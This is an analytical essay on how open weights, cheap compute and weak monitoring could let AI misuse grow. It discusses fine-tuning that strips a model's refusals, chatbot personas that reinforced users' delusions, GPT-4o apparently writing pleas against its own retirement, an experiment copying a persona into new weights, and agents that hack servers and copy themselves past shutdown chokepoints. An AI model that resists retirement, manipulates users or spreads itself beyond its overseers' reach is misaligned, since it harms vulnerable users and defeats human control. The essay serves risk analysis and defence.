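# Path dependence in AI risk: how open weights, cheap compute and missing monitoring could turn nuisances into severe harm

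## The argument: how weights, monitoring and compute price shape the harm

Path dependence in AI risk is the idea that the harm people do with an AI system depends on the order of earlier choices, because some of them are irreversible. These choices concern who may download a model, who monitors its use and what computing costs. Most of the harms start small, as spam, scams, clumsy hacking or chatbot personas that attract a devoted following. People who worry about path dependence think the history of these choices could determine whether such a nuisance becomes serious, even if the laws end up the same.

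### Weights, and who holds them

The models behind chatbots consist of numbers, called weights, arranged in connected layers. When a user types a question, a computer passes the text through these layers in turn to produce an answer. Engineers call this inference, as distinct from training, which produces the weights. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a large share of recorded human knowledge but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning teaches a chatbot to hold a conversation and to refuse requests. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the cost of the whole initial process at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Later rounds of fine-tuning are cheap by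 comparison.

Anyone who holds the weights can therefore continue training the model. Malicious fine-tuning can aim either to remove the model's refusals, so that users can access harmful capabilities it already has, or to teach it something harmful that it does badly or cannot do at all. These aims differ greatly in difficulty, and much of the disagreement about released models depends on which one a critic has in mind.

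How a developer offers a model determines whether outsiders hold its weights. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that the provider can then monitor requests, limit their rate and block a user at any time. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on hardware of their own choosing and leave off any filters the developer had placed around it. The refusals trained into the model come with the weights, but further training can remove them.

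Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access, because a person who can download a model may still be unable to run it. In early 2025, running a large model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B required at least $200,000 worth of processors. It is often easier to rent machines from a cloud company or use a service that hosts open models. A hosting service can monitor its customers and turn them away, much as the original developer could. Some use of open models can therefore still be monitored, but a user whom one host rejects can run the same model somewhere else.

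### Path dependence in economics

Economists worked out the idea of path dependence in the 1980s, and their standard example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asked why the QWERTY layout had outlived its purpose. Around 1870, its inventor had rearranged the keys to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. The United States had perhaps 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s, and better mechanisms soon made jamming irrelevant. But touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had it.

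David attributed this lock-in to three causes. The keyboard had to match the layout typists had memorized, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and the typists' training was an investment that was hard to undo. He called a sequence path-dependent when events long past, including chance ones, have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

Arthur (1989) modelled this intuition in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Puffert's encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical example. Suppose half the buyers prefer technology A, which is initially worth 10 to them, against 8 for technology B, and the other half have the opposite taste. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value to everyone by 1. At first, market shares fluctuate depending on which buyers happen to arrive. Once A leads by more than twenty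 adoptions, even the buyers who initially preferred B gain more from A, and everybody chooses A from then on. Nobody could have predicted which technology would win from the buyers' tastes alone.

Path dependence is a narrower claim than "history matters" or "choices have consequences", though David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, complained that writers were using the phrases interchangeably. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, offers a cleaner test by asking whether the same events in a different order would change the result. If only the set of events matters, Page calls this "phat dependence" rather than path dependence. For example, a provider might run a hosted model with a weak filter in March and a strong one from June. The weak filter mattered to anyone it harmed in the spring, but the provider's later options are as wide as before,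 and the model it serves in July is the same as if the filter had always been strong.

Page also shows that a constraint that closes off options is enough to make a process path-dependent, even without increasing returns of Arthur's kind. This is the relevant case for AI, where the argument relies almost entirely on the last of David's ingredients, irreversible investment.

Puffert recounts the objections of two critics of the economic theory, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. They disputed the keyboard story, citing research that put the advantage of the rival Dvorak layout at two to six percent at most. They also argued that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate will usually avoid it. Both conditions seem hard to meet for released models. Everyone with a copy would have to agree to delete it. Foresight is poor because, as Rescorla observes, better attack techniques may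 later strip the safeguards from a model that its developer had considered safe.

### The steps of the argument

The argument about AI starts with an existing nuisance, such as someone who uses a model to write scam messages and mostly fails. While the provider hosts the model, it can notice the pattern and close the account, retrain the model or switch it off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how quickly a provider can reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the previous version.

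OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b because it published the model's weights. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. A model becomes much harder to get if a site stops offering it, but people who already have copies keep them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also treat it as a basic fact that open-weight models cannot be recalled, and nobody on either side of the debate seems to contest this.

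A person running their own copy of a model has no account to lose, and the number of attempts they can make depends on the price of compute. Monitoring is the remaining safeguard, because if nobody sees the failed attempts, nobody can warn the targets or stop the attacker before one succeeds.

*Persona self replication experiment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes an early version of this argument about chatbot personas that spread among users. OpenAI managed to suppress the personas, but only because it controlled the weights and hardware, it was willing to train against them, and no other developer offered to host them. The essay suggests that the suppression might have failed if any one of these conditions had been missing.

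### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are illustrative and describe no real attack. In the first case, 1,000 attackers use a provider's model, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes times the chance per attempt. If the provider bans every attacker after five attempts, the expected number is at most 1,000 × 5 × 0.001, or 5. In the second case, each attacker has a private copy of the model and a budget of $500.

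| Situation | Attempts per attacker | Expected successes | Attackers who succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, ban after 5 attempts | 5 | 5 | about 5 |
| Own copy, $1 an attempt | 500 | 500 | about 394 |
| Own copy, $0.50 an attempt | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 632 |

Losing the ban multiplies the expected successes by a hundred, while halving the price only doubles them. More interesting is how the two interact. On the hosted model a fall in price changes nothing, because the ban bites at five attempts whatever they cost. Once the ban is gone, every further fall in price feeds straight through to the number of successes. (The ban has to hold, of course. If each attacker can open ten accounts, the hosted figure rises from 5 to 50.)

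So far this shows only that release matters. To show path dependence, consider two worlds in which the same two decisions are made in a different order. A developer decides to publish its model's weights, and a government forbids publication and requires providers to ban abusers. In the first world, the developer publishes before the government acts. In the second, the government acts first, so the developer hosts the model instead. A year later, both worlds have the same rules.

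Suppose that in the first world only one attacker in ten kept a copy or can find one. Those 100 people still produce 50 expected successes at $1 an attempt, and the 900 on hosted models add 4.5, for a total of 54.5. The second world has 5. Both worlds now have the same rules, but the first has more than ten times as many expected successes because the decisions were made in a different order.

The difference between the two worlds may not last. David discusses processes with an absorbing state, one that a system can enter but never leave. If there is only one such state, the system ends up there whatever route it takes, and he calls its fate "pre-destined". Release looks like an absorbing state. If every capability reaches open weights sooner or later, through a leak, a rival's release or cheaper training, then both worlds end up the same and the order of decisions affects only the date.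 Path dependence in the strict, long-run sense requires more than one possible end state. For example, defenders might finish their work before the weights become available, so that the weights do little damage, or early release might lead to a harm that nobody can repair. This is a real weakness in the loose form of the argument, which usually rests on the assumption that whatever a developer withholds stays out of reach. Delay may still help a good deal, but only if somebody uses the time.

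The arithmetic treats attempts as independent, but real attempts affect one another. Targets who have seen one scam grow wary of the next, which lowers the success rate, and attackers learn from failure, which raises it. The 0.1% average could also hide large differences between people. Perhaps one attacker in a thousand has the skill to succeed every time and the other 999 never will. The first row of the table would still show five successes, but all five would belong to one person, and a lower price would not produce a second successful attacker.

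A more serious problem for the argument is that each attempt may have no chance of success. If a model cannot do what the attacker needs, repeated attempts will not help. A scammer can make up for poor messages by sending more of them, but making a weapon takes a series of difficult steps, and volume helps little with a step that neither the model nor its user can manage.

### Five conditions for serious harm

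For malicious fine-tuning of a released model to cause serious harm, then, several things have to be true at once.

1. The dangerous capability is already in the model, or further training can put it there.
2. The attacker has the weights.
3. The attacker can afford the necessary data and computing.
4. Nobody who could intervene sees the use.
5. Neither defences nor physical obstacles stop the result.

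The two aims of malicious fine-tuning differ on the first condition. Removing refusals adds no knowledge. It exposes what the model had already learned, and if that was harmless, the attacker gains little beyond a model that refuses less. Rescorla mentions an experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone. Obtaining the nuclear material is much harder, and better information does not help with that. Physical obstacles offer less protection against chemical and biological weapons, because many of the starting materials are easy to obtain and laboratory technique is a larger part of the difficulty.

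Having a model's weights and avoiding monitoring usually go together, but not always. An attacker may run an open-weight model on a monitored service. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights, which opens a route to misuse that does not depend on the weights being released.

### An early statement, and what has changed since

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues set out much of this reasoning in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023), when open-weight models were far weaker. They define risk as the product of hazard (how severe and common the sources of harm are), exposure to those sources, and vulnerability to their effects. They claim only that cheaper fine-tuning raises hazard. They leave exposure and vulnerability for later work, and most of what stops an attack after it starts affects those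 two factors.

Fine-tuning an AI model is getting cheaper. A technique called LoRA, for instance, cut the number of values that fine-tuning has to adjust in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, by a factor of about ten thousand, with little apparent loss of quality. A later method combined LoRA with lower numerical precision and reduced the memory requirement fifteenfold. Groups are also increasingly sharing costs by pooling scattered computers or merging models that different people have fine-tuned for different skills.

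Chan and colleagues illustrate the effect of falling costs with small non-state groups that want to carry out a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers these groups' costs without changing their motives, so somewhat more of them should find the attempt worthwhile. Chan and colleagues think it would not help defenders equally, at least where the defender is a state trying to deter attackers. States struggle to identify culprits mainly because they lack sensors in the right places, and jurisdiction makes it hard to punish culprits abroad, and a better model solves neither problem. This reasoning is plausible for deterrence but weaker for defence in general. They concede that in computer security, cheap fine-tuning could help defenders find flaws first, so that more attacks might do less total damage.

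Cost sharing worries them for a different reason. It could allow scattered and perhaps anonymous developers to produce many capable models. Most of these developers would have legitimate purposes, but expert testing is too slow and expensive to keep up with so many models.

They already distinguished clearly between removing safeguards and adding skills. Removing safeguards looked extremely cheap and needed no rare data. They were much less certain that an attacker could find the data to teach a model weapons chemistry, because some of the relevant knowledge is tacit and has never reached the internet. They also admitted that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for such an attack. And they acknowledged the benefits of cheap fine-tuning, including independent safety research and models for minority languages that no large developer would serve.

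In an appendix, Chan and colleagues estimate how long withholding a model's weights could keep dangerous models out of most people's reach, even though training costs are falling fast. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost halves every nine months, training such a model would cost $1,000 after about 12 years. They suggest using that time to develop defences such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. The halving rate comes from research on computer vision, and if the cost halved every six months, the wait would be a little over eight years. The estimate also assumes that nobody else releases comparable weights in the meantime, which has turned out to be its weak point. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only six to twelve months.

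Of the other things that have changed since 2023, capability has changed the most. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, the best models could do apprentice-level security tasks in 2023 and some tasks that normally require ten years' experience in 2025. In July 2026, Rescorla reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that researchers had already demonstrated similar abilities with open-weight models. The first condition is therefore no longer just a forecast, at least for hacking.

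The expertise barrier has weakened too. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker with a capable AI agent can hand it much of the engineering. Often no engineering is needed, since Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, found roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Chan and colleagues had hoped for models that resist harmful retraining, but progress has been slow. AISI reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current resistant fine-tuning within minutes. Whether attackers can get the data to add a skill that a model lacks remains about as uncertain as before.

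Rescorla argues that capable open-weight models are already out and will stay out, so restricting new ones cannot keep determined attackers from using AI, and defenders should concentrate on the harm downstream. Many who accept that releases are irreversible would resist this conclusion, but it is also an argument from path dependence, because it rests on earlier releases that nobody can reverse. It is persuasive for anything the existing open models do well. It is weaker for an ability that only hosted models have so far, where the question is marginal risk, meaning what a new release would add to the tools people already have.

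## Spiral personas: a nuisance its developer could end

In the spring of 2025, people began posting on Reddit on behalf of chatbots that they believed had woken up. Most of these users were talking to GPT-4o, a hosted model from OpenAI. In long conversations, the chatbot had taken a name, claimed to be conscious and written pages about recursion and "the Spiral". Many users then began spreading its messages. Lopez (2025) named these characters Spiral Personas in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*.

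A persona is the character a model plays in a conversation. A few paragraphs of text can be enough to bring one out, without changing the model's weights. A persona can spread through people pasting text, unlike an agent that spreads by copying its own files.

Only OpenAI held the weights of the model that produced these personas in large numbers, and it stopped offering that model in ChatGPT in February 2026. Few nuisances from AI have been easier to reverse, which suggests how much reversing them can depend on one company holding the weights.

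### What Lopez observed

Lopez went through "hundreds if not thousands" of Reddit accounts, and some other sites, without AI help in case a model sabotaged the work. She pieced together a typical sequence, though she warns that the order varied. In April a user reports that their chatbot has awakened. In May they introduce it on Reddit with a manifesto, and the two start signing posts together as a "dyad". Posts about the user's earlier interests taper off. By June many pairs have a project, such as a website, a Discord server or a campaign for AI rights. By July some users have stopped writing their own comments and only carry messages between two chatbots.

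Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in another user's chatbot. A "spore" is a longer description of one persona, which lets a user restore it in a new conversation or try it on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

It is less clear how much the seeds mattered. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's March 2026 follow-up, reports that the behaviour usually appeared without one. She also induced something like it in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). That was months before the wave began. So the tendency was probably latent in ordinary models, and a seed may do little more than trigger it. One commenter on Lopez's essay compared this to prion disease, in which a misfolded protein makes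 its neighbours misfold without passing on much information. GPT-4o stood out because it adopted these personas unprompted.

GPT-4o had been out since May 2024, but Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025, so something in the model must have changed. The surge came at the start of April, which is why Lopez suspects a March 27 update more than the flattering version that OpenAI released in late April and soon withdrew. If she is right, the withdrawal left this problem in place for months, because a provider has to identify the change that caused a problem before it can reverse it.

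TechRepublic reports an estimate from Lopez of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, and calls the number uncertain. Lopez elsewhere puts ChatGPT's daily users at roughly 190 million, so this would be about one user in 19,000. She could count only people who posted in public, which also limits her list of the strongest predictors, including heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. She had no comparison group, so the list is better read as an impression.

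### Harm to users

The most direct evidence of harm comes from users' own accounts. One commenter on Lopez's essay set out to study the personas but, from April to late June 2025, had grandiose delusions and little appetite, and wrote a series of blog posts about an impossible theory of physics. CivAI quotes a Reddit user who apologized for earlier posts and blamed the chatbot for inducing psychosis. Another user believed for six months that their AI might be conscious, until replies from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged that belief.

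News organizations have reported similar cases. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes Micky Small, a screenwriter who spent two months of 2025 in what the article calls an AI rabbit hole. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* covers users who describe delusions that ChatGPT encouraged. These reports concern AI-fuelled delusions in general, and it is hard to tell how many such cases involved a Spiral Persona.

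It is much less certain how common the harm was. Lopez thinks most of the cases she saw were harmful, mainly because the chatbot reinforced false beliefs, but she says psychosis was the exception and some relationships looked benign. She kept the details of the delusions private to protect the people who had them, so nobody else can check her judgement.

The commenter nostalgebraist objected to the idea of parasitism, arguing that someone who sincerely believes a sentient being needs help, and posts on its behalf, seems more like a misguided altruist than a parasite's host. Lopez answered that a host's good motives do not make the relationship harmless. She added that she had tried to write that most instances did no harm but found she could not honestly say so. Her reply is fair, but it rests on one person's reading of public posts.

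Pollak, who studies AI-associated delusions from a clinical perspective, has read many conversations that ended very badly. Even so, he says in *Spiralware*, a survey from August 2026, that he suspects much of the wider experience is benign or even valuable. He adds that nobody yet has a systematic picture of how people use AI for spiritual purposes or which uses do harm.

Other parts of Lopez's account are conjecture. She attributes goals to the persona rather than the model, and she takes seriously the possibility that the persona is sentient. Part of her evidence is that many chatbots described the break between conversations as an "ache". Nyx (2026), in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, replies that the chatbots had learned from largely the same text and that users were passing the same phrases around, so the chatbots' agreement is weak evidence. Nyx also points out that if one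 model started most of the cases, its weights must be a good part of the explanation. This matters for path dependence because OpenAI controlled the weights but not the prompts.

### How OpenAI ended the wave

The LessWrong essay on persona replication, published in April 2026, describes how OpenAI first trained its models not to support awakened personas, then rerouted suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

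OpenAI first retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and many users grieved as if a friend had died. Within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports. An OpenAI employee remarked that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. OpenAI retired the model again on February 13, 2026, and this time the retirement lasted. Posts about the Spiral then fell sharply, according to TechRepublic's summary of reporting by The Verge.

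It is unclear which measure had the most effect. Lopez saw the phenomenon decline from August 2025, when GPT-4o was gone for only a few days. Perhaps the subscription requirement kept new users away from it, or the restored version was tamer, as many users suspected. By March 2026 about half of the accounts she followed had stopped posting about the Spiral. In August 2026 TechRepublic still reported that about half were active, so the committed users seem to have carried on, and the main change was that far fewer new users joined.

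OpenAI (2026) explained the retirement of GPT-4o without mentioning personas. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (which would still be 190,000 people out of 190 million daily users) and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. The first two measures may well have targeted the personas, but the claim that the retirement did is the essay's inference.

The essay's three conditions for this outcome were control, willingness and the lack of a refuge elsewhere. The evidence that OpenAI had control is good, although it did not use all of that control. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o stayed available through the API, the paid interface for software developers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were already building their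 own substitutes that February. Most people who had grown attached to a persona probably lacked the skill or patience for that, so removing the model from the app was enough to stop the wave. OpenAI can also still remove GPT-4o from the API if it needs to.

Although OpenAI had full control over GPT-4o in August 2025, it gave way to its customers, and the model stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. A provider can always withdraw a hosted model, but it may not want to when the people most affected are also the most eager to keep it.

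The refuge condition fits the facts least well. CivAI found that users moved personas to Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek, and anyone could download capable open-weight models throughout 2025. Lopez predicted that the personas would persist in such models whatever the large companies did. Some personas did persist, but nothing on the scale of the original wave followed. According to the essay, this is because a persona is more than its prompt, and pasting a conversation into different weights does not reliably bring back the same character. If so, refuge would require the original weights or a way to retrain other weights to suit the persona.

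### The replication experiment

The essay's experiment tried the second option, using a fairly popular persona from Reddit and its prompt (the instructions the model reads before the conversation starts). The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it favoured the persona even without the prompt. This model, called the "original" below, stood in for weights that already favour a persona.

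Next the experimenters brought in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model from Anthropic. Sonnet explained to the original how fine-tuning works and asked what a successor should preserve. It condensed the answers into a specification listing seven types of user, ten topics, ten behaviours, 16 vocabulary terms and eight things to avoid. Sonnet then followed the specification to write the user's side of 50 new conversations, and the original, with its persona prompt, wrote the replies. They then fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o only on those 50 conversations.

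As a test of whether the persona had taken hold, each model rated seven descriptions of its own identity from −2 to +2, without seeing the persona prompt. One described the persona, and the preference score is that description's rating minus the average of the other six. Base GPT-4o scored −1.08, the original +0.88 and the copy +1.38.

The change from the base model is large, and almost all of it came from the persona's own rating, since the average rating of the six alternatives stayed at about 0.6. The original rated the persona +1.50 on average, and the copy rated it +2.00, the top of the scale. The experimenters take the copy's higher score as a sign that the persona's specification produced better training data than their own, but each score averages only four trials, so the gap is two points in total.

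They also trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same 50 conversations. Its preference for the persona was +0.42, against +0.25 for the untrained version. Over four trials, that gap totals less than one point on the rating scale, so it could easily be noise. The experimenters note that the replies were in GPT-4o's style, which made the transfer harder. Untrained Llama already leaned slightly towards the persona, whereas untrained GPT-4o leaned clearly against it.

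In a second test, the original was given two answers to the same question, its own and another model's, and had to pick out its own. If it could not tell them apart, it should be right about 25 times in 50.

| Whose answer stood beside the original's | Times the original picked its own, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Base GPT-4o, no prompt | 50 |
| Base GPT-4o with the persona prompt | 11 |
| The original's weights, no prompt | 48 |
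| The original's weights with the persona prompt | 26 |
| The copy, no prompt | 49 |
| The copy with the persona prompt | 29 |
| Retrained Llama with the persona prompt | 26 |

The experimenters' main result is 29 out of 50, or 58%, for the copy with its prompt. A judge that was guessing would score at least this far from 50% about a third of the time (p = 0.32). This result is compatible with a perfect copy, but also with a judge that would recognize itself 70% of the time in a longer test. The experimenters say that 5,000 questions would probably reveal some difference.

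The prompt is a bigger problem for the result. Without it, the original told the copy's answers from its own 49 times out of 50. With it, the original chose even base GPT-4o's answer over its own 39 times. Most of what the original responded to therefore seems to come from the prompt, which anyone could already paste into a chatbot in 2025. The essay reports no test of an untrained Llama with the same prompt, so its results don't show whether fine-tuning helped Llama pass.

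The judge's choices also depended on the wording of the instructions. In an earlier version of the test, the experimenters asked which answer felt as if it came from an entity with the same identity, and the original preferred Llama's answers to its own 74% of the time. They concluded that it was choosing exaggerated versions of itself. When they rewrote the instructions to warn against caricature, the figure dropped to 48%.

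It is also a stretch to say that the persona replicated itself. People chose the persona, built the pipeline and paid for the training, and Sonnet did much of the planning. They tested only one persona, picked partly because its prompt included mechanisms for keeping the persona going. The essay's answer is that GPT-4o marks the lowest level of ability at which personas could spread, and that later models would need much less help. This is plausible for the engineering, but the 2025 wave depended on people becoming attached to a chatbot, which the experiment did not examine.

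The experiment shows that 50 machine-written conversations can make a persona the default in a model that used to reject it, but it is not evidence that personas can now escape a provider. The retrained Llama is the copy that matters for an argument about irreversible releases, and the evidence of transfer is weakest for that model.

### Does the route of transmission set the harm?

Lopez used "parasite" as a description, and Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, asked what the term would predict if taken literally. On the literal reading, the parasite is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona can be sincerely kind and still be part of a pattern that harms users as it spreads.

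Biologists have found that the way a parasite spreads affects how much it can harm its host and still spread. A parasite that passes through close contact needs a host well enough to meet others, while one that survives outside the body can kill its host once enough of it has reached the surroundings. Douglas applies this to chatbots. A persona that depends on a private relationship lasting months should be fairly mild, because a user in hospital stops coming back. A persona that spreads through public posts can do more damage, since the user only has to function long enough to post, and a public breakdown may even attract attention. If the persona spreads by getting text into the training data of future models, it no longer depends on the user once the text is uploaded. And when models pass it directly to other models, selection no longer favours personas that keep people well.

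Douglas said that if the theory is right, there should be distinct variants by late 2026, each working differently to suit its own route. If the phenomenon still looked uniform by then, or if single personas combined several routes, that would count against the theory. He added that the variants might take longer to appear if few people were affected.

The prediction has not held up well so far. Pollak's survey does find variety, including apps that speak as the user's "higher self", chatbots built on a guru's archive, and prompt scripts that people copy from Reddit into their own chatbots. But entrepreneurs and influencers designed many of these products, and they mix the routes freely. The Architect, for example, began as a free custom version of ChatGPT that Robert Edward Grant announced to about 700,000 Instagram followers. It is now a premium feature on a streaming service, and Grant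 has consulted it at Stonehenge in front of paying pilgrims. Douglas also expected spirals and similar imagery to change faster than the behaviour, but the scripts on Reddit still invoke "the Mirror and the Flame".

The best candidate for a separate variant comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that it had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days and that its agents seem to have created a religion called Crustafarianism. This at least fits the idea that a different route produces a different strain. It is unclear whether the religion has any connection to Spiral Personas or has hurt anybody.

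OpenAI's control helps least against spread through training data, because the company cannot recall posts that other developers may already have collected. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) cites reporting from The Verge that many Spiralist accounts drew almost no readers and that some seemed to be writing for future training sets. Newer models can still produce similar behaviour under some conditions, but so could Gemma, which was not trained on those posts. Nyx proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with the Spiralist text and one without. This would show whether the text contributes to the behaviour, but it would be expensive.

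The central claim, that the route determines the harm, can't be tested because there are no figures on harm by route. Douglas also expected subtler personas to appear within months if developers began suppressing the obvious ones. Posts declined instead, though they would also have declined if the personas had become well hidden.

Douglas's caveats have held up better than his predictions. He warned that developers can change the environment in which these patterns spread, and that whole lineages might die out when a company replaces a model. One commenter on his essay thought that new cases had stopped appearing at scale when GPT-4o ended, and took this as evidence that the behaviour came from the model's training rather than from patterns that spread independently. The other possibility is that the patterns did spread independently, but selection had too few new users to act on once GPT-4o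 was gone. A popular open-weight model with the same tendencies would help to distinguish the two explanations, because no company could switch it off.

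## Agents that copy themselves

Spiral Personas depended on people to carry their text from one chatbot to another, but an AI agent could do this for itself. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, use websites and keep notes, so it can work through a long task with little supervision. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay published on LessWrong in March 2026, described how such agents might spread between servers without anyone's permission, and how people might stop them.

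The essay is mainly about OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, which became very popular early that year. The program is public, and the model behind it usually runs on a company's servers. OpenClaw agents differ only in a few text files, totaling about 50 KB, that hold each agent's personality and instructions. To copy itself, an agent has to get a server, install OpenClaw there, upload its files and start the program. The essay's author thinks current models can easily do this. One commenter was less sure, because almost every agent they had used failed the puzzles websites use to block bots.

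Copying a model is much harder. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, roughly 20 million times as much as the agent's files. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the files would upload in a fraction of a second and the weights in about nine days. Companies also guard the weights of their hosted models. An OpenClaw agent avoids the problem by leaving the model where it is, but then somebody has to pay for inference every time the agent acts.

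Copies made at an owner's request are harmless, but unsupervised copies are a worry, especially if they run scams or use up other people's resources. The Moltbunker project already advertises a network where agents could run and replicate "without centralized gatekeepers". The essay's author suspects it is a cryptocurrency scam, but expects that something similar could work within a year.

### Four places to stop an agent

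The essay lists four ways to shut the agent down, but somebody has to notice it first, and it looks much like any other web application that calls a language model.

The company that hosts an agent's server can switch the server off. This works well if the agent runs on an ordinary cloud service, but badly if it hides on the dark web or spreads its work over many machines. The model's provider can refuse the agent's requests. In March 2026 only a few companies had models good enough to run an agent for long, so their refusal would have been a major obstacle. Banks and card companies can cut off the agent's money, although cryptocurrency is harder to block. Defenders can also exploit security flaws in the agent's own software. OpenClaw has had many such flaws, but its developers patch them quickly.

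If the agent runs on an open-weight model, only the second of these disappears outright, because the agent no longer sends requests to a company that could refuse them. It still needs a computer, and one that can run a large model is expensive and fairly conspicuous, so the hosting company and the payment become more useful places to intervene. Those two also disappear if the agent breaks into other people's machines.

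| Who or what could stop it | Hosted model | Open-weight model, rented machine | Open-weight model, hijacked machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server host | Can close the account | Can close the account | Must first discover the break-in |
| Model provider | Can refuse requests | No provider | No provider |
| Payments | Can block server and model fees | Can block server fees | Nothing to pay |
| Software flaws | In the agent program | In the agent program and the software running the model | The same |

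An agent that rents an open-weight model from a hosting service is an intermediate case, since it can switch to another service if the first one refuses to serve it.

### The comparison with computer viruses

According to the essay, these agents are unlikely to threaten civilization and are comparable to computer viruses. Both need somebody else's machine and can be used for anything from mischief to theft, and people lose money, time and trust to both even when each infection is minor. An ordinary virus spreads easily but, unlike an agent, cannot work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

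Viruses can also be hard to eradicate. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized servers and arrested people in an operation against the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year.

Evolution could make agents even harder to remove. An agent can edit its own files, its copies inherit the edits, and the versions that survive and spread become more common. The author thinks that people could suppress a small early population, at least for a while, but that a large and varied one might be much harder or even impossible to remove. This is the kind of path dependence that Page's test identifies, because the same countermeasures would achieve less if they came later. One commenter compared this to antibiotic resistance and argued that the worst response would be to suppress most of the agents and then stop, leaving the hardiest to multiply.

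None of this has to happen. The author told another commenter that many evolutionary lineages go extinct, and that the outcome depends on how well agents hide and how often a random edit helps them. The author put the chance of serious harm from self-copying agents in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams that people start themselves. The commenter who raised antibiotic resistance gave even odds of seeing any such agents by the end of the year. By early December there seemed to be no public report of one spreading outside a test.

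### Whether open models have caught up

Another commenter expected the danger to grow once open-weight models matched the best hosted models of early 2026, and guessed that this would take six to nine months. They had been running an OpenClaw agent on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, and found it expensive and passive, as it kept asking for permission. They thought it was capable of spreading by itself but showed no tendency to. Somebody could remove that reluctance from an open-weight model.

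The British institute AISI had been measuring the skills an agent needs to copy itself since April 2025, using a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining money and computers, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a model on new machines, and staying in operation. AISI also considered agents that copy only their files, which it labelled "API only". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks. The score is generous because it is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time would score above 50%. RepliBench also scores each skill separately, so a model can do well on most of them and still fail to combine them.

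Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence by telling an agent to break into a server, steal the login details and install a working copy of a model there. Each server had one simple security flaw and no other defences. The hosted models could not copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba instead.

| Model that ran the agent | Weights | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
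|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Hosted | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Hosted | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Hosted | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

In May 2026, then, the best open-weight model in the test was well ahead of the best hosted model of a year earlier, but far behind Opus 4.6. The refusals are interesting too. Opus 4.6 turned down only four of 40 requests, so its passivity in everyday use offers little protection against someone who tells it to spread. (Many of the prompts presented the task as a security exercise, which probably helped.)

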